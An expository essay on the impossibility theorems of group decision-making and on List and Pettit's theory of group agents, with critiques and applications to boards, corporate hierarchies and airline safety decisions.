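To choose what to do, a group needs values as well as beliefs. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent works out the expected value of an act by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could do this by combining its members' beliefs and, separately, their values. They required the group to adopt any beliefs that all its members share, and never to choose an act if every member prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one fixed member.

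Suppose two partners are considering a merger. Partner A is almost sure the merged firm will expand abroad, and would like it to. Partner B is almost sure it will stay at home, and would like that. Both assign a value of 0 to not merging.

| | Chance of expanding abroad | Value if it does | Value if it stays at home | Expected value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |
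| Partner B | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| **Averaged beliefs and values** | **0.5** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Both partners want to merge, but a firm that averages their beliefs and their values is indifferent. If the merger is worth 0.1 less to each partner, both still expect to gain 0.7, but the firm now expects to lose 0.1 and turns it down. Adopting A's beliefs wouldn't be enough to change this, because the averaged values are the same whether or not the firm expands, so the firm would also have to give A's values more weight.

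A group whose members agree on the probabilities avoids this difficulty. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that such a group can respect its members' unanimous preferences by using a weighted sum of their values. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) recounts how Mongin extended the negative result in 1995. When beliefs differ, a group generally can't have a single set of probabilities and values and also respect every unanimous preference, unless one member is a dictator.

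The firm could instead average the partners' expected values, which gives 0.8 and respects their agreement. But then its values would depend on the facts, because it would in effect favour whichever partner had made the better prediction. A's values would count nine times as much as B's if the firm expands abroad, and one-ninth as much if it stays at home.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

It isn't obvious that the firm should follow its partners' agreement. Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity because it rests on conflicting beliefs. In Dietrich's example, the citizens of a state all want it to leave a union. Some expect leaving to open the state to the wider world, others expect it to isolate the state, and each group likes the result it expects.

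At least one of the partners is badly wrong about the merger, and if they agreed on the probabilities, they would no longer both favour it. If both gave expansion a probability of *p*, A's expected value would be 2*p* − 1 and B's would be 1 − 2*p*, which can't both be positive. With the cost of 0.1 each, the merger leaves the partners 0.2 worse off in total whatever happens, provided we can compare their gains and losses, which averaging already requires.

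On the other hand, both partners have consented, and we usually let people bet against each other on a horse race, even though they agree to the bet only because their beliefs conflict. To overrule the partners, the firm would need some reason to trust its averaged opinion more than either of theirs. Their consent seems a good reason to go ahead if only they bear the consequences, but a weaker one if they are deciding for shareholders or citizens, who need somebody to be right about the facts.

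In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a compromise in which a group must respect its members' agreement only about acts whose results depend on events to which all members give the same probability. Groups can then be rational in the standard sense at any given moment, and their beliefs and values must both be weighted sums of their members'.

Dietrich thinks this condition still applies to some spurious agreements. People may all believe that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich's own condition applies only when members agree about every probability.

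A more serious problem with averaging beliefs appears when the members learn something. Dietrich adapts a story from Gilboa and colleagues about two gentlemen who are considering a duel:

| | First gentleman is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
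| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.10** | **0.40** |

They then learn that the second gentleman doesn't have a better weapon. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the pair's probability that the first is stronger should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. But if the gentlemen update separately, they arrive at 94 and 50 per cent, and the average is only 72. So although averaged probabilities are coherent at any one time, they aren't coherent over time. A bookmaker who foresaw this could sell the pair a one-euro bet on the first gentleman's strength for 83 cents, refundable if the second has a better weapon, and buy it back for 72 cents once they learned that he doesn't.

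Dietrich proves that a group can avoid this, while meeting his unanimity condition and a continuity condition, only by combining its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. To combine the beliefs of two equally weighted members, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to one.

This doesn't lead the partners to merge, because the group's probability of expanding abroad is still 0.5 and its averaged values are still 0. The three judges can't use the method at all, because every possible account of the case has a probability of zero for at least one of them.

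### Acting only by unanimity

A group can also do without joint probabilities and values, and change course only when every member wants to. List and Pettit describe a similar way around Arrow's theorem, in which the group ranks one option above another only if all its members do, and otherwise ranks the two equally.

It is strange to call the options in such cases "equally good". Suppose the council members disagree about whether the library or the clinic is better, and would still disagree if the library cost slightly more. Under this rule, the clinic is exactly as good as the library at either price, yet everyone agrees that the library is better at the lower price. It seems more accurate to say that the council's preferences are incomplete, and that it does not rank the library and the clinic.

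Incomplete preferences needn't make the council easy to exploit. If it changes its plans only when all three members think the change is worth the fee, the architect can't sell it even the first change. After any series of changes it does make, every member prefers the final plan to the original one, even counting the fees, so the council can't pay fees only to return to its original plan.

The same reasoning applies to bets. If every member expects to gain from each bet that a committee accepts, the bets together can't be certain to leave every member worse off, but they can still leave the members worse off in total. The two partners would both vote for the merger at a cost of 0.1 each, although together they are certain to lose 0.2.

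This protection depends on keeping the existing plans when members disagree. If the council tossed a coin between options it couldn't rank, it might exchange the library for the clinic and then the clinic for the more expensive library. Every member would then prefer the original plans.

The unanimity rule can also make a committee miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose two members share a fund and both want it to grow, but one thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain and the other thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Someone offers them two bets. The first wins three euros if it rains and loses two if it doesn't, and the second wins three if it stays dry and loses two if it rains. If they judge each bet separately, the member who expects dry weather vetoes the first and the member who expects rain vetoes the second. Taking both bets would have earned them one euro in any weather.

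A committee of this kind can be coherent without having a single goal. A council that starts with plans for a library builds the library, but the same people with the same preferences would build a clinic if they had started with plans for one. The council isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent council would switch for a small saving and this one would not.

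## What the theorems show about groups as agents

List and Pettit believe that many groups stay coherent enough to count as agents, and they use the impossibility theorems to work out how such a group must form its views. They don't conclude that firms, parties and courts are bound to be incoherent, although the theorems can seem to prove it.

### The argument for irreducible group agents

Their argument has five steps:

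1. An agent needs attitudes that are consistent enough to act on.
2. No acceptable rule guarantees consistent attitudes to a group that decides each question only by its members' votes on that question.
3. A group that is reliably an agent must therefore hold some views that the votes on those questions don't settle.
4. So nobody can read its attitudes off its members' attitudes one proposition at a time.
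5. So the group is an agent in its own right, and talk of its beliefs and intentions is more than shorthand for theirs.

Only the second step is a theorem, and the words "acceptable" and "guarantees" matter. Dictatorships and, on some agendas, veto rules guarantee consistency, but few groups would accept them. Majority voting also stays consistent if the members' opinions happen to align. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) therefore claims only that a group can't have both full responsiveness to its members and collective rationality "for sure". On this view, an agent is something we can expect to stay coherent, and we have no reason to expect that of a group that relies on luck.

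Pettit also explains why a group would try to keep its judgments consistent. As with the party's votes on tax and spending, a group's earlier judgments eventually imply an answer to a new question, and most members may disagree with that answer. If the group sides with those members, its actions can no longer all serve the same purpose, and its supporters and outsiders stop taking it seriously. If it instead drops an old commitment whenever one is inconvenient, nobody can rely on its commitments. Pettit concludes that such groups will usually let their earlier judgments decide the later ones, much as the premise-based rule does. He calls this "collectivizing reason", which means holding the group's judgments as a whole to the standards of consistent reasoning, instead of leaving each member to be consistent alone.

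The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued in the 1970s that groups have no attitudes of their own. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions, for example, is just to say that all or most workers are. Pettit's best counterexample is the three employees' vote on giving up a pay rise for a safety guard:

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
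|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee C | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Under the premise-based rule, the company judges that it should make the sacrifice, although every employee thinks it shouldn't. On Quinton's account, a group's view is whatever all or most of its members think, so the company's view is that it shouldn't make the sacrifice.

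More recent theories of shared intention require more than Quinton did. According to Michael Bratman, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends this because they both intend it, and both are aware of this. Pettit thinks that such theories help to explain what makes an attitude a group's attitude, but that meeting their conditions doesn't ensure that the group's attitudes are consistent with each other. The members could knowingly accept a convention that the group believes whatever the majority votes for that day, and the group would then be as incoherent as the three-judge court.

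Pettit's group agent has no senses or memory apart from its members'. It judges yes or no, without degrees of confidence, and usually has views only on matters that concern its purpose. It can't exist without its members, but Pettit counts it as a separate agent because it forms attitudes that can differ completely from theirs.

In their 2011 book, *Group Agency*, List and Pettit accept that a group's agency depends wholly on how its members behave and how they are organised. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's main philosophical interest lies in the tension between this individualism and the claim that group agents are irreducible. The workplace vote shows how both can be true. Someone who knew all the employees' votes and the company's procedure could work out its decision, but the votes on the sacrifice alone would point to the wrong answer. Group agents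 are therefore irreducible only in the weak sense that a group's view on a question cannot always be worked out from its members' views on that question alone.

### Made, not born

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born". On his account, members make a group into an agent by setting up procedures, noticing when its judgments conflict, and dealing with those conflicts. He rejects a view he traces to Hegel, that some higher force turns a collection of people into a single agent.

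A group can resolve contradictions in its views without a fixed formula. List and Pettit describe a "straw-vote procedure", in which a group that finds a contradiction considers every revision that would remove it and then votes on which to make. The employees could take a straw vote on all four questions, see the conflict, and decide whether to change the company's view of the danger, the guard, the loss or the sacrifice. This gives the group something like a person's ability to go back and forth between conflicting beliefs before giving one up.

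This procedure can fail because the vote on revisions can itself produce a Condorcet cycle, as Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* Each employee might most want to drop the premise they already reject. If their second choices differ in a certain way, majorities will prefer changing the view of the guard to changing the view of the danger, the danger to the loss, and the loss to the guard. Somebody would then have to compromise, or a chair would have to decide.

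The philosopher Leo Townsend asks who makes a group into an agent. If a group must reason as a unit before it counts as an agent, it can't be the agent that sets up the procedures that let it reason. The natural reply is that individuals can set them up. One person can draft a charter, another can read out last month's minutes, and everyone can agree to treat the result as the company's view. Pettit likewise expects an account of group judgment to rest on conventions that the members know they share. But on this account the members do most of the reasoning, and several critics think that reasoning belongs only to individuals.

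### How rational an agent has to be

None of the main objections identifies a mistake in the theorems. Some critics deny that the theorems support List and Pettit's conclusion about what groups are, and others question how many groups face the problem.

Sugden (2012), in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a review of List and Pettit's book, asks why the argument should require more consistency of groups than of people, who often hold inconsistent beliefs and are still agents. Pettit, however, expects a group to be rational only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions, and accepts that it may sometimes live with a contradiction, openly or secretly.

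But this concession weakens the rest of the argument. In a given group, majority voting on connected questions may produce contradictions only rarely. If an agent can tolerate an occasional contradiction, a group that follows its majorities might be coherent enough to be an agent. Its attitudes could then be derived from its members' votes, and the inference from agency to irreducibility would fail for that group. Pettit can answer that a group which notices the contradiction and does nothing about it isn't responding to reasons as an agent should, so its willingness to make corrections matters more than how often it needs them.

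Flanagan objects that List and Pettit's argument relies on an unstated premise. In Flanagan's reconstruction, they hold that the group intentions we recognise in everyday and scientific talk can't all be both rational and fixed by a rule, such as majority voting. They assume that all of these intentions are rational and infer that some aren't fixed by a rule. This inference works only if we can recognise a group's intention without relying on the rule that produced it.

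Flanagan thinks this premise is false. We can learn what a prime minister intends without knowing anything about neurons, because the prime minister knows and can tell us, directly or through a spokesperson. A company can't tell its spokesperson what it intends, so the spokesperson has to know how the directors voted and what rule turns their votes into a company decision. If every group intention we can recognise comes from a rule, and no such rule guarantees rationality, then some group intentions aren't fully rational.

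Flanagan finds support for this in how people talk about courts. People say that a court decided whatever most of its judges voted for, even when the judges' published reasons show that majorities rejected the grounds for that outcome. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater*, a 1949 US Supreme Court case, Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities" had combined to produce the result. People still treat such a result as the court's decision, but they are less willing to say that a group intends something when its preferences run in a circle. Flanagan therefore suggests that groups meet a minimal standard of rationality that excludes circular preferences but allows decisions that don't fit the group's beliefs.

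*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes testing such claims on the Supreme Court. Sometimes only a minority of the justices support the Court's stated premises, while a majority supports a different rationale. If judges in later cases give the stated premises and the majority's rationale equal weight as precedent, they treat the Court as having a mind of its own. They treat the Court's views as reducible to its members' if they give the majority's rationale more weight.

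One problem with Flanagan's argument is that we also learn about intentions from behaviour. Flanagan replies that behaviour other than speech can reveal anger but not something as specific as a decision to offer a particular contract. This seems too strict for organisations. A competitor who sees a supermarket chain buying sites and hiring managers in a new country can tell that it intends to open shops there, without knowing who voted for the plan.

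The other problem is that the premise-based rule is explicit and always gives the employees' company consistent judgments. Flanagan knows this, but argues that a group which reaches consistency by formula hasn't reflected on the conflict and so isn't rational. The theorems don't require reflection, and neither does List and Pettit's argument if they claim only that a group's attitude on a question doesn't follow from its members' attitudes on that question alone. Flanagan's objection is more effective against some of their bolder statements, such as that on some matters a group's attitudes "are not a systematic function" of its members' attitudes. The theorems don't support that statement, since the premise-based rule is such a function.

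### Members who keep control

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues against List and Pettit's view that group agents are real. In another paper, Moen argues that List and Pettit underestimate strategic interaction between members, and that ascribing agency to a group doesn't help us predict or explain what it does. Moen leaves open the possibility that we are right to hold some groups responsible for their actions.

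Strategic voting can reverse the outcome in the workplace example. Each premise passes by a single vote, and each employee is in the majority on two of them, so any one employee can stop the sacrifice by voting against a premise they believe. All three oppose the sacrifice, so it would be surprising if none of them did this. An observer who thinks of the company as an agent that believes in the danger, trusts the guard and can bear the cost will wrongly expect it to buy the guard, but could predict the outcome correctly by asking what the employees want.

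The theorems aren't affected, because they concern how a rule turns votes into group judgments, whether or not the votes are honest. List and Pettit's conclusion about agency also holds in part. If Employee A stops the sacrifice by voting that the danger isn't serious, the company makes the decision its members want, but two of the three employees reject its official view of the danger. Strategic voting has moved the mismatch from the decision to one of the reasons. Still, the company holds this odd view because Employee A wanted to keep the pay rise, which is the kind of explanation Moen thinks we should look for.

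How much this matters depends on the members' motives. People who care about the group's reasons, or who would be embarrassed to deny something obvious, may vote honestly and accept the result. List and Pettit also say in their book that anyone who wants to argue with a group or put pressure on it has little chance of keeping track of it person by person, because its behaviour depends on its members' behaviour in such a complicated way. This is plausible for a customer of a large bank, but less so for someone dealing with the three owners of a workshop.

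*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) makes the broader objection that logical argument can't establish that collective entities exist. Spiegel starts from the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how humans learned to hunt together. People who run to the same shelter in a storm each have their own aim, while hunters who chase an antelope together have a common aim, and each knows that the others share it. If some want to hunt antelope and others hares, and they can't do both, they need a way to choose, such as a majority vote. Spiegel holds that the case is fully described by saying that a rule combines individual intentions into a coordinated one, so there is no need to add a group that has the intention.

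The employees' company is a harder case than the hunters, because none of the employees individually intends to make the sacrifice. Spiegel could answer that they intend to remain a group and to accept the result of its procedure. That would explain why they go along with the sacrifice, without the need for a further agent. List and Pettit can accept this, since they agree that the company consists of nothing but organised people. They and Spiegel disagree about whether also treating the company as an agent explains more, and the theorems can't settle that.

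### Which propositions are the reasons?

Kornhauser and Sager doubt that the lessons of the court example extend to groups in general. They use "integrity" to mean the coherence between reasons and decisions that one might hope for in a single person. They conclude that "perfect integrity is impossible for groups", because the majority view on the reasons can conflict with the majority view on the outcome. They criticise Pettit for thinking that the reasons should normally prevail when this happens.

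One of their examples concerns a drastic cut in car emissions. Everyone agrees that the cut is justified only if dangerous warming is coming and new technology won't prevent it. One policymaker accepts both claims. Another expects the warming but thinks technology will prevent it. A third doesn't expect the warming but agrees that technology wouldn't prevent it. Majorities therefore accept each claim, but two of the three policymakers oppose the cut. Suppose the policymaker who supports the cut is only 60 per cent sure of each claim and treats them as independent. The chance that both are true is then 36 per cent, so even this policymaker ought to oppose the cut, but the group would still approve it by voting on the separate claims. With other degrees of confidence, voting on the separate claims would be the better guide. Kornhauser and Sager see no general reason to trust small factual judgments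 over large ones.

Moral questions raise a different difficulty. Suppose a third of a community wants to keep restrictions on abortion, a third wants to ease them to promote gender equality, and a third wants to ease them to protect personal autonomy. Neither principle has majority support, but two thirds of the community believe the current law is unjust, and they may be surer of this than of the principle behind it. Kornhauser and Sager think the shared belief is then itself the community's reason for changing the law. A court can use legal doctrine to identify which judgments are the premises, but a legislature has nothing comparable.

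This doesn't affect the theorems, which apply to connected propositions regardless of which ones count as reasons, or the basic argument for irreducibility. If the group takes a position on every question and its majorities conflict, it has to overrule a majority somewhere, and Pettit allows that it may sometimes overrule one on a premise. But Kornhauser and Sager's examples do undermine a general preference for letting premises decide. The workplace vote also seems to give that preference little support, because the employees are deciding about their own pay and safety and all want the same outcome.

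A more serious doubt is whether every group needs a position on the reasons for its decisions. The members of many majorities agree on what to do for different reasons, and a legislature can pass a bill without voting on any of those reasons. Pettit replies that the decisions themselves will eventually conflict, as when a party's promises on tax and spending are inconsistent.

Kornhauser and Sager agree that a legislature can justify its laws by its reasons only if those reasons are consistent over time. If one law makes sense only if a claim is true and another only if it is false, passing both undermines the justification. But they think this requirement counts against Pettit's view. Legislatures would have to work out whether each new law rejects the basis of an old one and, if so, perhaps whether it repeals the old one. They doubt that this is feasible or good for democracy. Pettit thinks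 a group that wants to act effectively is under great pressure to meet some version of the requirement.

### Collective agency in causal models

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. This definition does not depend on whether the group has a mind or whether its attitudes differ from its members'.

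Causal games, which model who decides what, what each decision affects, and what each decision-maker wants, allow a precise definition of agency. Part of a system counts as an agent with a certain goal if it chooses rationally for that goal, however the rest of the system works. In the main version of this definition, choosing rationally means that no other way of choosing would give a better expected result. The definition is close to Pettit's idea that an agent must be able to pursue its purpose as circumstances change.

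Any behaviour is perfectly rational for a goal that values every outcome equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. A group is a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one decision-maker in place of several, faithfully represents the detailed model of the members.

The main example is the actor-critic method, a way of training a computer program by reward. One component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Neither is trained to maximise the reward itself, but accurate predictions lead the actor to rewarding actions, so the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises reward.

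The actor and the critic together have an aim that neither has alone, much as the company makes a sacrifice that none of its owners wants. But they don't vote on anything, and there is no contradiction to repair, so collective agency in this sense can arise without judgment aggregation. Jørgensen and colleagues mention schools of fish, which have no leader, and markets, which have no common objective, as groups that people might still see as unified.

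Voting mechanisms can also be measured by how far they turn a set of voters into a collective agent, which makes agency a matter of degree. Whether a group qualifies as an agent can depend on the standard of rationality, since some groups fail the main version of the standard but meet another.

This approach makes Moen's challenge easier to test, because we can check for each group whether a model with a single decision-maker predicts what the group does. If the employees vote honestly on the premises, a model of a company that weighs the danger, the guard and the cost will correctly predict that it buys the guard. If they vote strategically, that model fails, and a model of a company that follows the majority's wishes about the sacrifice predicts better.

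## Firms: boards, departments and competing explanations

Firms often fail to behave like a single decision-maker, and some writers see a link with the impossibility theorems. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* describes organisations that take one action while also taking another that undercuts it, because officers and sub-agencies who disagree each choose part of what the organisation does. The essay compares this with Arrow's theorem and suggests that no organisational design can guarantee much consistency. But it offers the comparison only as an analogy, and some of the causes it lists, such as staff not carrying out executives' decisions, don't involve combining members' views.

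### A test for blaming aggregation

Aggregation explains a conflict in what a group judges or does only if four conditions hold:

1. The questions bear on each other logically, so that some combinations of answers are inconsistent.
2. The group settles the questions separately.
3. Each member's own answers are consistent, but the members disagree in a pattern that makes the group's answers clash.
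4. Nobody with authority removes the clash.

A case fails the third condition if a director personally holds contradictory beliefs, because the board then repeats that director's mistake instead of creating its own. The fourth condition distinguishes a contradiction that comes up in a meeting from one that the firm later acts on.

A firm's behaviour alone can't show that the third condition holds. Suppose a company advertises a cheap product and then buys expensive parts for it. Its departments may disagree about what customers want, or the purchasing manager may earn a bonus for buying the best parts. To tell these explanations apart, an observer has to know what the people involved believe.

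### Chief executives and shareholders

The theorems are compatible with coherent firms. If a chief executive settles every linked question, like the judge who decides everything in the three-judge court, the firm's judgments are as consistent as the chief executive's. This breaches anonymity, but few people expect a firm to give all its employees' opinions equal weight.

Unequal power doesn't guarantee consistency, though. If three shareholders own 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a company, any two of them can outvote the third. If they hold the opinions of the three judges, their votes will contradict each other as the court's did. If the largest shareholder buys enough shares to own 51 per cent, the contradictions stop, because that shareholder wins every vote.

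A board whose directors have one vote each is in the same position as the court, however much power it has over the rest of the company. It may also have to fit its decisions to another body's, as in the corporations List and Pettit mention that must comply with policies their shareholders have endorsed. If the shareholders vote to limit debt and the board later votes for a factory that the company can't build without exceeding the limit, the two bodies have given inconsistent answers to linked questions.

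Outsiders may not see a firm's internal conflicts. Freeland and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) argue that firms are necessarily hierarchical, and that this hierarchy includes control over who may speak within the firm and on its behalf. A firm with one spokesperson can sound consistent while its departments work against each other, so the lack of public contradictions is weak evidence that it has a single goal.

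### What delegation brings back

In *Horizontal dilemmas* (1992), a chapter of *Managerial Dilemmas*, the political scientist Gary Miller explains that nobody knows enough to direct everyone else in a firm as if they were robots. A dictator can combine conflicting preferences neatly but may judge difficult questions very badly. Firms therefore depend on specialists, whose expertise gives them power of their own.

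Suppose a manufacturer is planning a new product and lets each department decide the question it knows most about (bold marks the answer that each department has the authority to give):

| | Does the launch need the new production line? | Will the line be ready by spring? | Launch in spring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Engineering | yes | **no** | no |
| Marketing | no | no | **yes** |
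| **Firm** | **yes** | **no** | **yes** |

Each department's views are consistent. Marketing, for instance, wants a spring launch because it thinks the old line will do. But the firm plans to launch the product in spring even though it needs a new line that won't be ready by then. Majority voting would have produced the same three answers, so the firm meets the first three conditions of the test. It also meets the fourth if nobody steps in.

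Delegating decisions to separate departments can also lead a firm to accept two claims that contradict each other, which majority voting never does if each member is consistent. If Sales decides that an order will ship in May, and Production decides that the factory will stay shut until June, both decisions stand. The departments disagreed and each had the power to decide, so explaining the contradiction doesn't require an impossibility theorem. Much of the everyday inconsistency of firms may have this simpler cause.

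### Why no hierarchy is neutral

A chief executive with the final word still chooses from the options other people send up. In *The Impossibility of a Neutral Hierarchy* (1989), Thomas Hammond and Paul Thomas concluded that a firm generally can't arrange its reporting lines in a way that has no effect on its decisions. Every hierarchy has to group people somehow, such as by product or region. The grouping determines which options lower-level managers compare, and therefore which ones reach the top.

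The effect is easy to produce with three people. A company can afford one of four projects: cars or vans, for sale at home or abroad. Its chief executive and two managers, Lena and Omar, rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | cars at home | vans at home | vans abroad | cars abroad |
| Lena | vans at home | cars at home | cars abroad | vans abroad |
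| Omar | vans abroad | vans at home | cars abroad | cars at home |

If the company groups its work by region, Lena runs the home market and Omar runs the foreign market. Both propose vans, and the chief executive chooses to sell them at home. If the company groups its work by product, Lena runs cars and proposes selling them at home, while Omar runs vans and proposes selling them abroad. The chief executive then chooses to sell cars at home. In either structure, neither manager could get a better result by proposing something else.

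Both structures give a definite answer, so the company doesn't contradict itself. But if it reorganises, it switches from vans to cars even though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider might reasonably think its goal had changed. The order of votes had the same effect on the party's tax and spending programme.

Jo and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, reached a similar result with a model of government agencies. In the model, agency heads find it burdensome to control subordinates, so they do so only partly. As a result, different structures lead to different policies even when the people are the same. The model also undermines the "ally principle", the idea that politicians do best to delegate to agencies that share their views, because the head's views may not determine what the agency does.

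A firm's structure can even give a small minority control without anyone issuing an order. Suppose 27 employees work in nine teams of three, and each team leader recommends whatever at least two of the three want. Three directors each follow at least two of their three team leaders, and the chief executive follows at least two of the three directors. Eight employees can then outvote the other 19 if they are spread in pairs across four teams, with two of those teams under one director and two under another. With one more layer of the same kind, 16 people out of 81 are enough.

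This hierarchy breaches anonymity, because the outcome depends on where people sit in it as well as how many hold each opinion. It still doesn't guarantee consistency. If everyone under the first director holds Judge 1's opinions, everyone under the second Judge 2's, and everyone under the third Judge 3's, the chief executive receives the same contradictory answers the court reached and passes them on.

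### Two departments and a result that both dislike

Miller took another argument from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* by the economist Amartya Sen (1970). Sen proved that a group can't always give at least two people control over a matter of their own and also prefer one outcome to another whenever all its members do. The second requirement is the weak Pareto principle, and *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes Sen's result as an inconsistency between this principle, freedom and universal domain. In Miller's application, a department's discretion replaces a person's freedom.

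Suppose Sales decides whether to accept custom orders or only standard ones, and Production decides whether to work in large or small batches. Sales likes custom orders but cares more about small batches, which speed up delivery. Production likes large batches but cares more about avoiding custom orders.

| | Sales ranks it | Production ranks it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom orders, small batches | 1st | 4th |
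| Standard orders, small batches | 2nd | 2nd |
| Custom orders, large batches | 3rd | 3rd |
| Standard orders, large batches | 4th | 1st |

Sales prefers to accept custom orders and Production prefers large batches, each regardless of what the other does. The firm therefore makes custom orders in large batches. Both departments rank this third of the four possible combinations and would rather have standard orders in small batches.

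If we try to work out the firm's own preferences, we get a cycle. The firm ranks custom orders in large batches above standard orders in large batches, because Sales decides about orders. It ranks standard orders in large batches above standard orders in small batches, because Production decides about batches. And it ranks standard orders in small batches above custom orders in large batches, because both departments do.

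The firm stays where it is and behaves quite predictably, rather than going round this circle, because neither department can improve matters by changing only its own decision. But its behaviour doesn't serve the departments' shared preference. They could fix this by trading concessions, if each trusted the other to keep its promise, or the chief executive could impose the better plan after learning how both departments rank the outcomes. There would be no conflict if Sales cared only about orders and Production only about batches, because the same decisions would then give both departments their favourite result.

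The example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. The departments may face this dilemma even if they agree about every fact. Sen's theorem shows that no rule for ranking outcomes can always respect both the departments' separate powers and the preferences they share. To explain why this firm ends up with the worse outcome, we also have to look at what each department stands to gain.

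### Goals that take turns

The best-known rival explanation comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of people with different goals who never fully resolve their conflicts. Each department works on its own part of a problem with its own target, such as steady production or a certain level of sales. The firm is usually satisfied with good enough results on each goal, and doesn't search for the best overall plan. It also attends to its goals in turn, so it may keep production steady until customers complain and then disrupt production to satisfy them.

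On this account, a firm's decisions depend more on timing than on voting, so we should expect a firm to change direction after it misses a target, even if its managers' opinions and the people with the power to decide stay the same. The aggregation account gives no reason to expect this, since the same opinions combined by the same rule always give the same result.

Cyert and March also thought that spare resources, which they called slack, let a firm tolerate incompatible demands. A rich company can hold enough stock to satisfy both Sales and Production, but conflicts between them should sharpen when money runs short. The judgment aggregation theorems include no such link between contradiction and wealth.

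### People who don't want to cooperate or don't know how

In *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) survey a different set of explanations from economics. They divide failures into incentive problems, where people don't want to act in the organisation's interests, and problems of bounded rationality, where people lack the time, information or understanding to do so.

Their account of delegation starts from the fact that individual work is usually easier to measure and reward than cooperation. A powerful division manager may buy parts that suit the division, although the company would save money if every division used the same ones. Taking decisions away from such managers improves coordination but wastes their local knowledge and weakens their individual efforts.

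Garicano and Rayo use the FBI as an example. A field agent can follow leads on assigned cases or work with colleagues to find wider patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. The bureau's decentralised structure suited the first task and had made it successful at fighting crime, but they argue that it also played a crucial part in the intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. This failure could have happened without a vote, or even any disagreement within the bureau about the terrorist threat.

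The incentive account predicts that a firm can become more coherent by changing how it pays people. Rewards for a division's results encourage managers to look after the division, so the firm can encourage cooperation by tying rewards to the whole company's results instead. If the purchasing manager starts buying standard parts after such a change, and beliefs and authority have stayed the same, then aggregation wasn't the problem.

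Bounded rationality suggests another remedy, better communication. It should help in mergers like those Garicano and Rayo describe, where the two firms' employees misunderstood each other because they used incompatible terms. It would not necessarily help the three-judge court, whose majorities can conflict even when every judge knows exactly what the others think.

Communication also affects whether anyone with authority can repair a clash. Garicano and Rayo discuss subordinates who hide compromising information from a boss to protect the boss from the consequences of knowing it. A chief executive in that position has the power to make the firm consistent but doesn't know there is anything to fix.

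Garicano and Rayo call their cases "parables" and don't offer them as direct evidence of causes. They chose organisations that had failed, which may differ from others in many ways, and failures look more predictable in hindsight. One of the more systematic studies they cite, Thomas (2011), found that firms that decentralise product choice end up with too many products. This fits the incentive account, though Miller's argument about departments with separate powers could also explain it.

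Economists still explain the structure of firms mainly in these terms. For example, the review by Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025) in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* focuses on how information and incentives determine whether a firm delegates a decision.

### Safety and profit in airlines

Airlines are well suited to studying conflicting goals because safety costs money and serious accidents leave a public record. In *Safe or Profitable?*, Gaba and Greve (2019) studied how airlines changed their fleets after accidents. They combined industry-wide data on passenger aircraft with airlines' accident records worldwide, counting only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. They measured an airline's response by whether it sold aircraft, since replacing models with poor safety records is expensive.

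INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that airlines with low profits responded more than those with high profits, although one might expect the reverse because profitable airlines can afford to respond. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 per cent after such an accident, compared with 29 per cent for those with high profits. Among airlines with below-average safety records, those with low profits were 50 per cent more likely to sell than those with high profits.

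Gaba and Greve argue that managers of a struggling airline worry about its survival because another accident could put it out of business. When a firm misses several goals, its managers give priority to the one that seems most important for survival. This explanation builds on Cyert and March's idea that firms react to missed targets, but it doesn't fit a simple version in which firms attend to one goal at a time. Under that version, an airline that was short of profit would have turned its attention to profit and responded less to the accident. Gaba and Greve also argue that theories of coalitions and internal politics can't accurately predict what firms with conflicting goals will do.

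The sales figures alone don't show why managers sold aircraft. A struggling airline might also sell them after an accident because passengers stay away. But if Gaba and Greve are right, an airline whose priorities seem to shift with its profits may be pursuing one goal, survival, the whole time, so changing priorities are poor evidence of incoherence.

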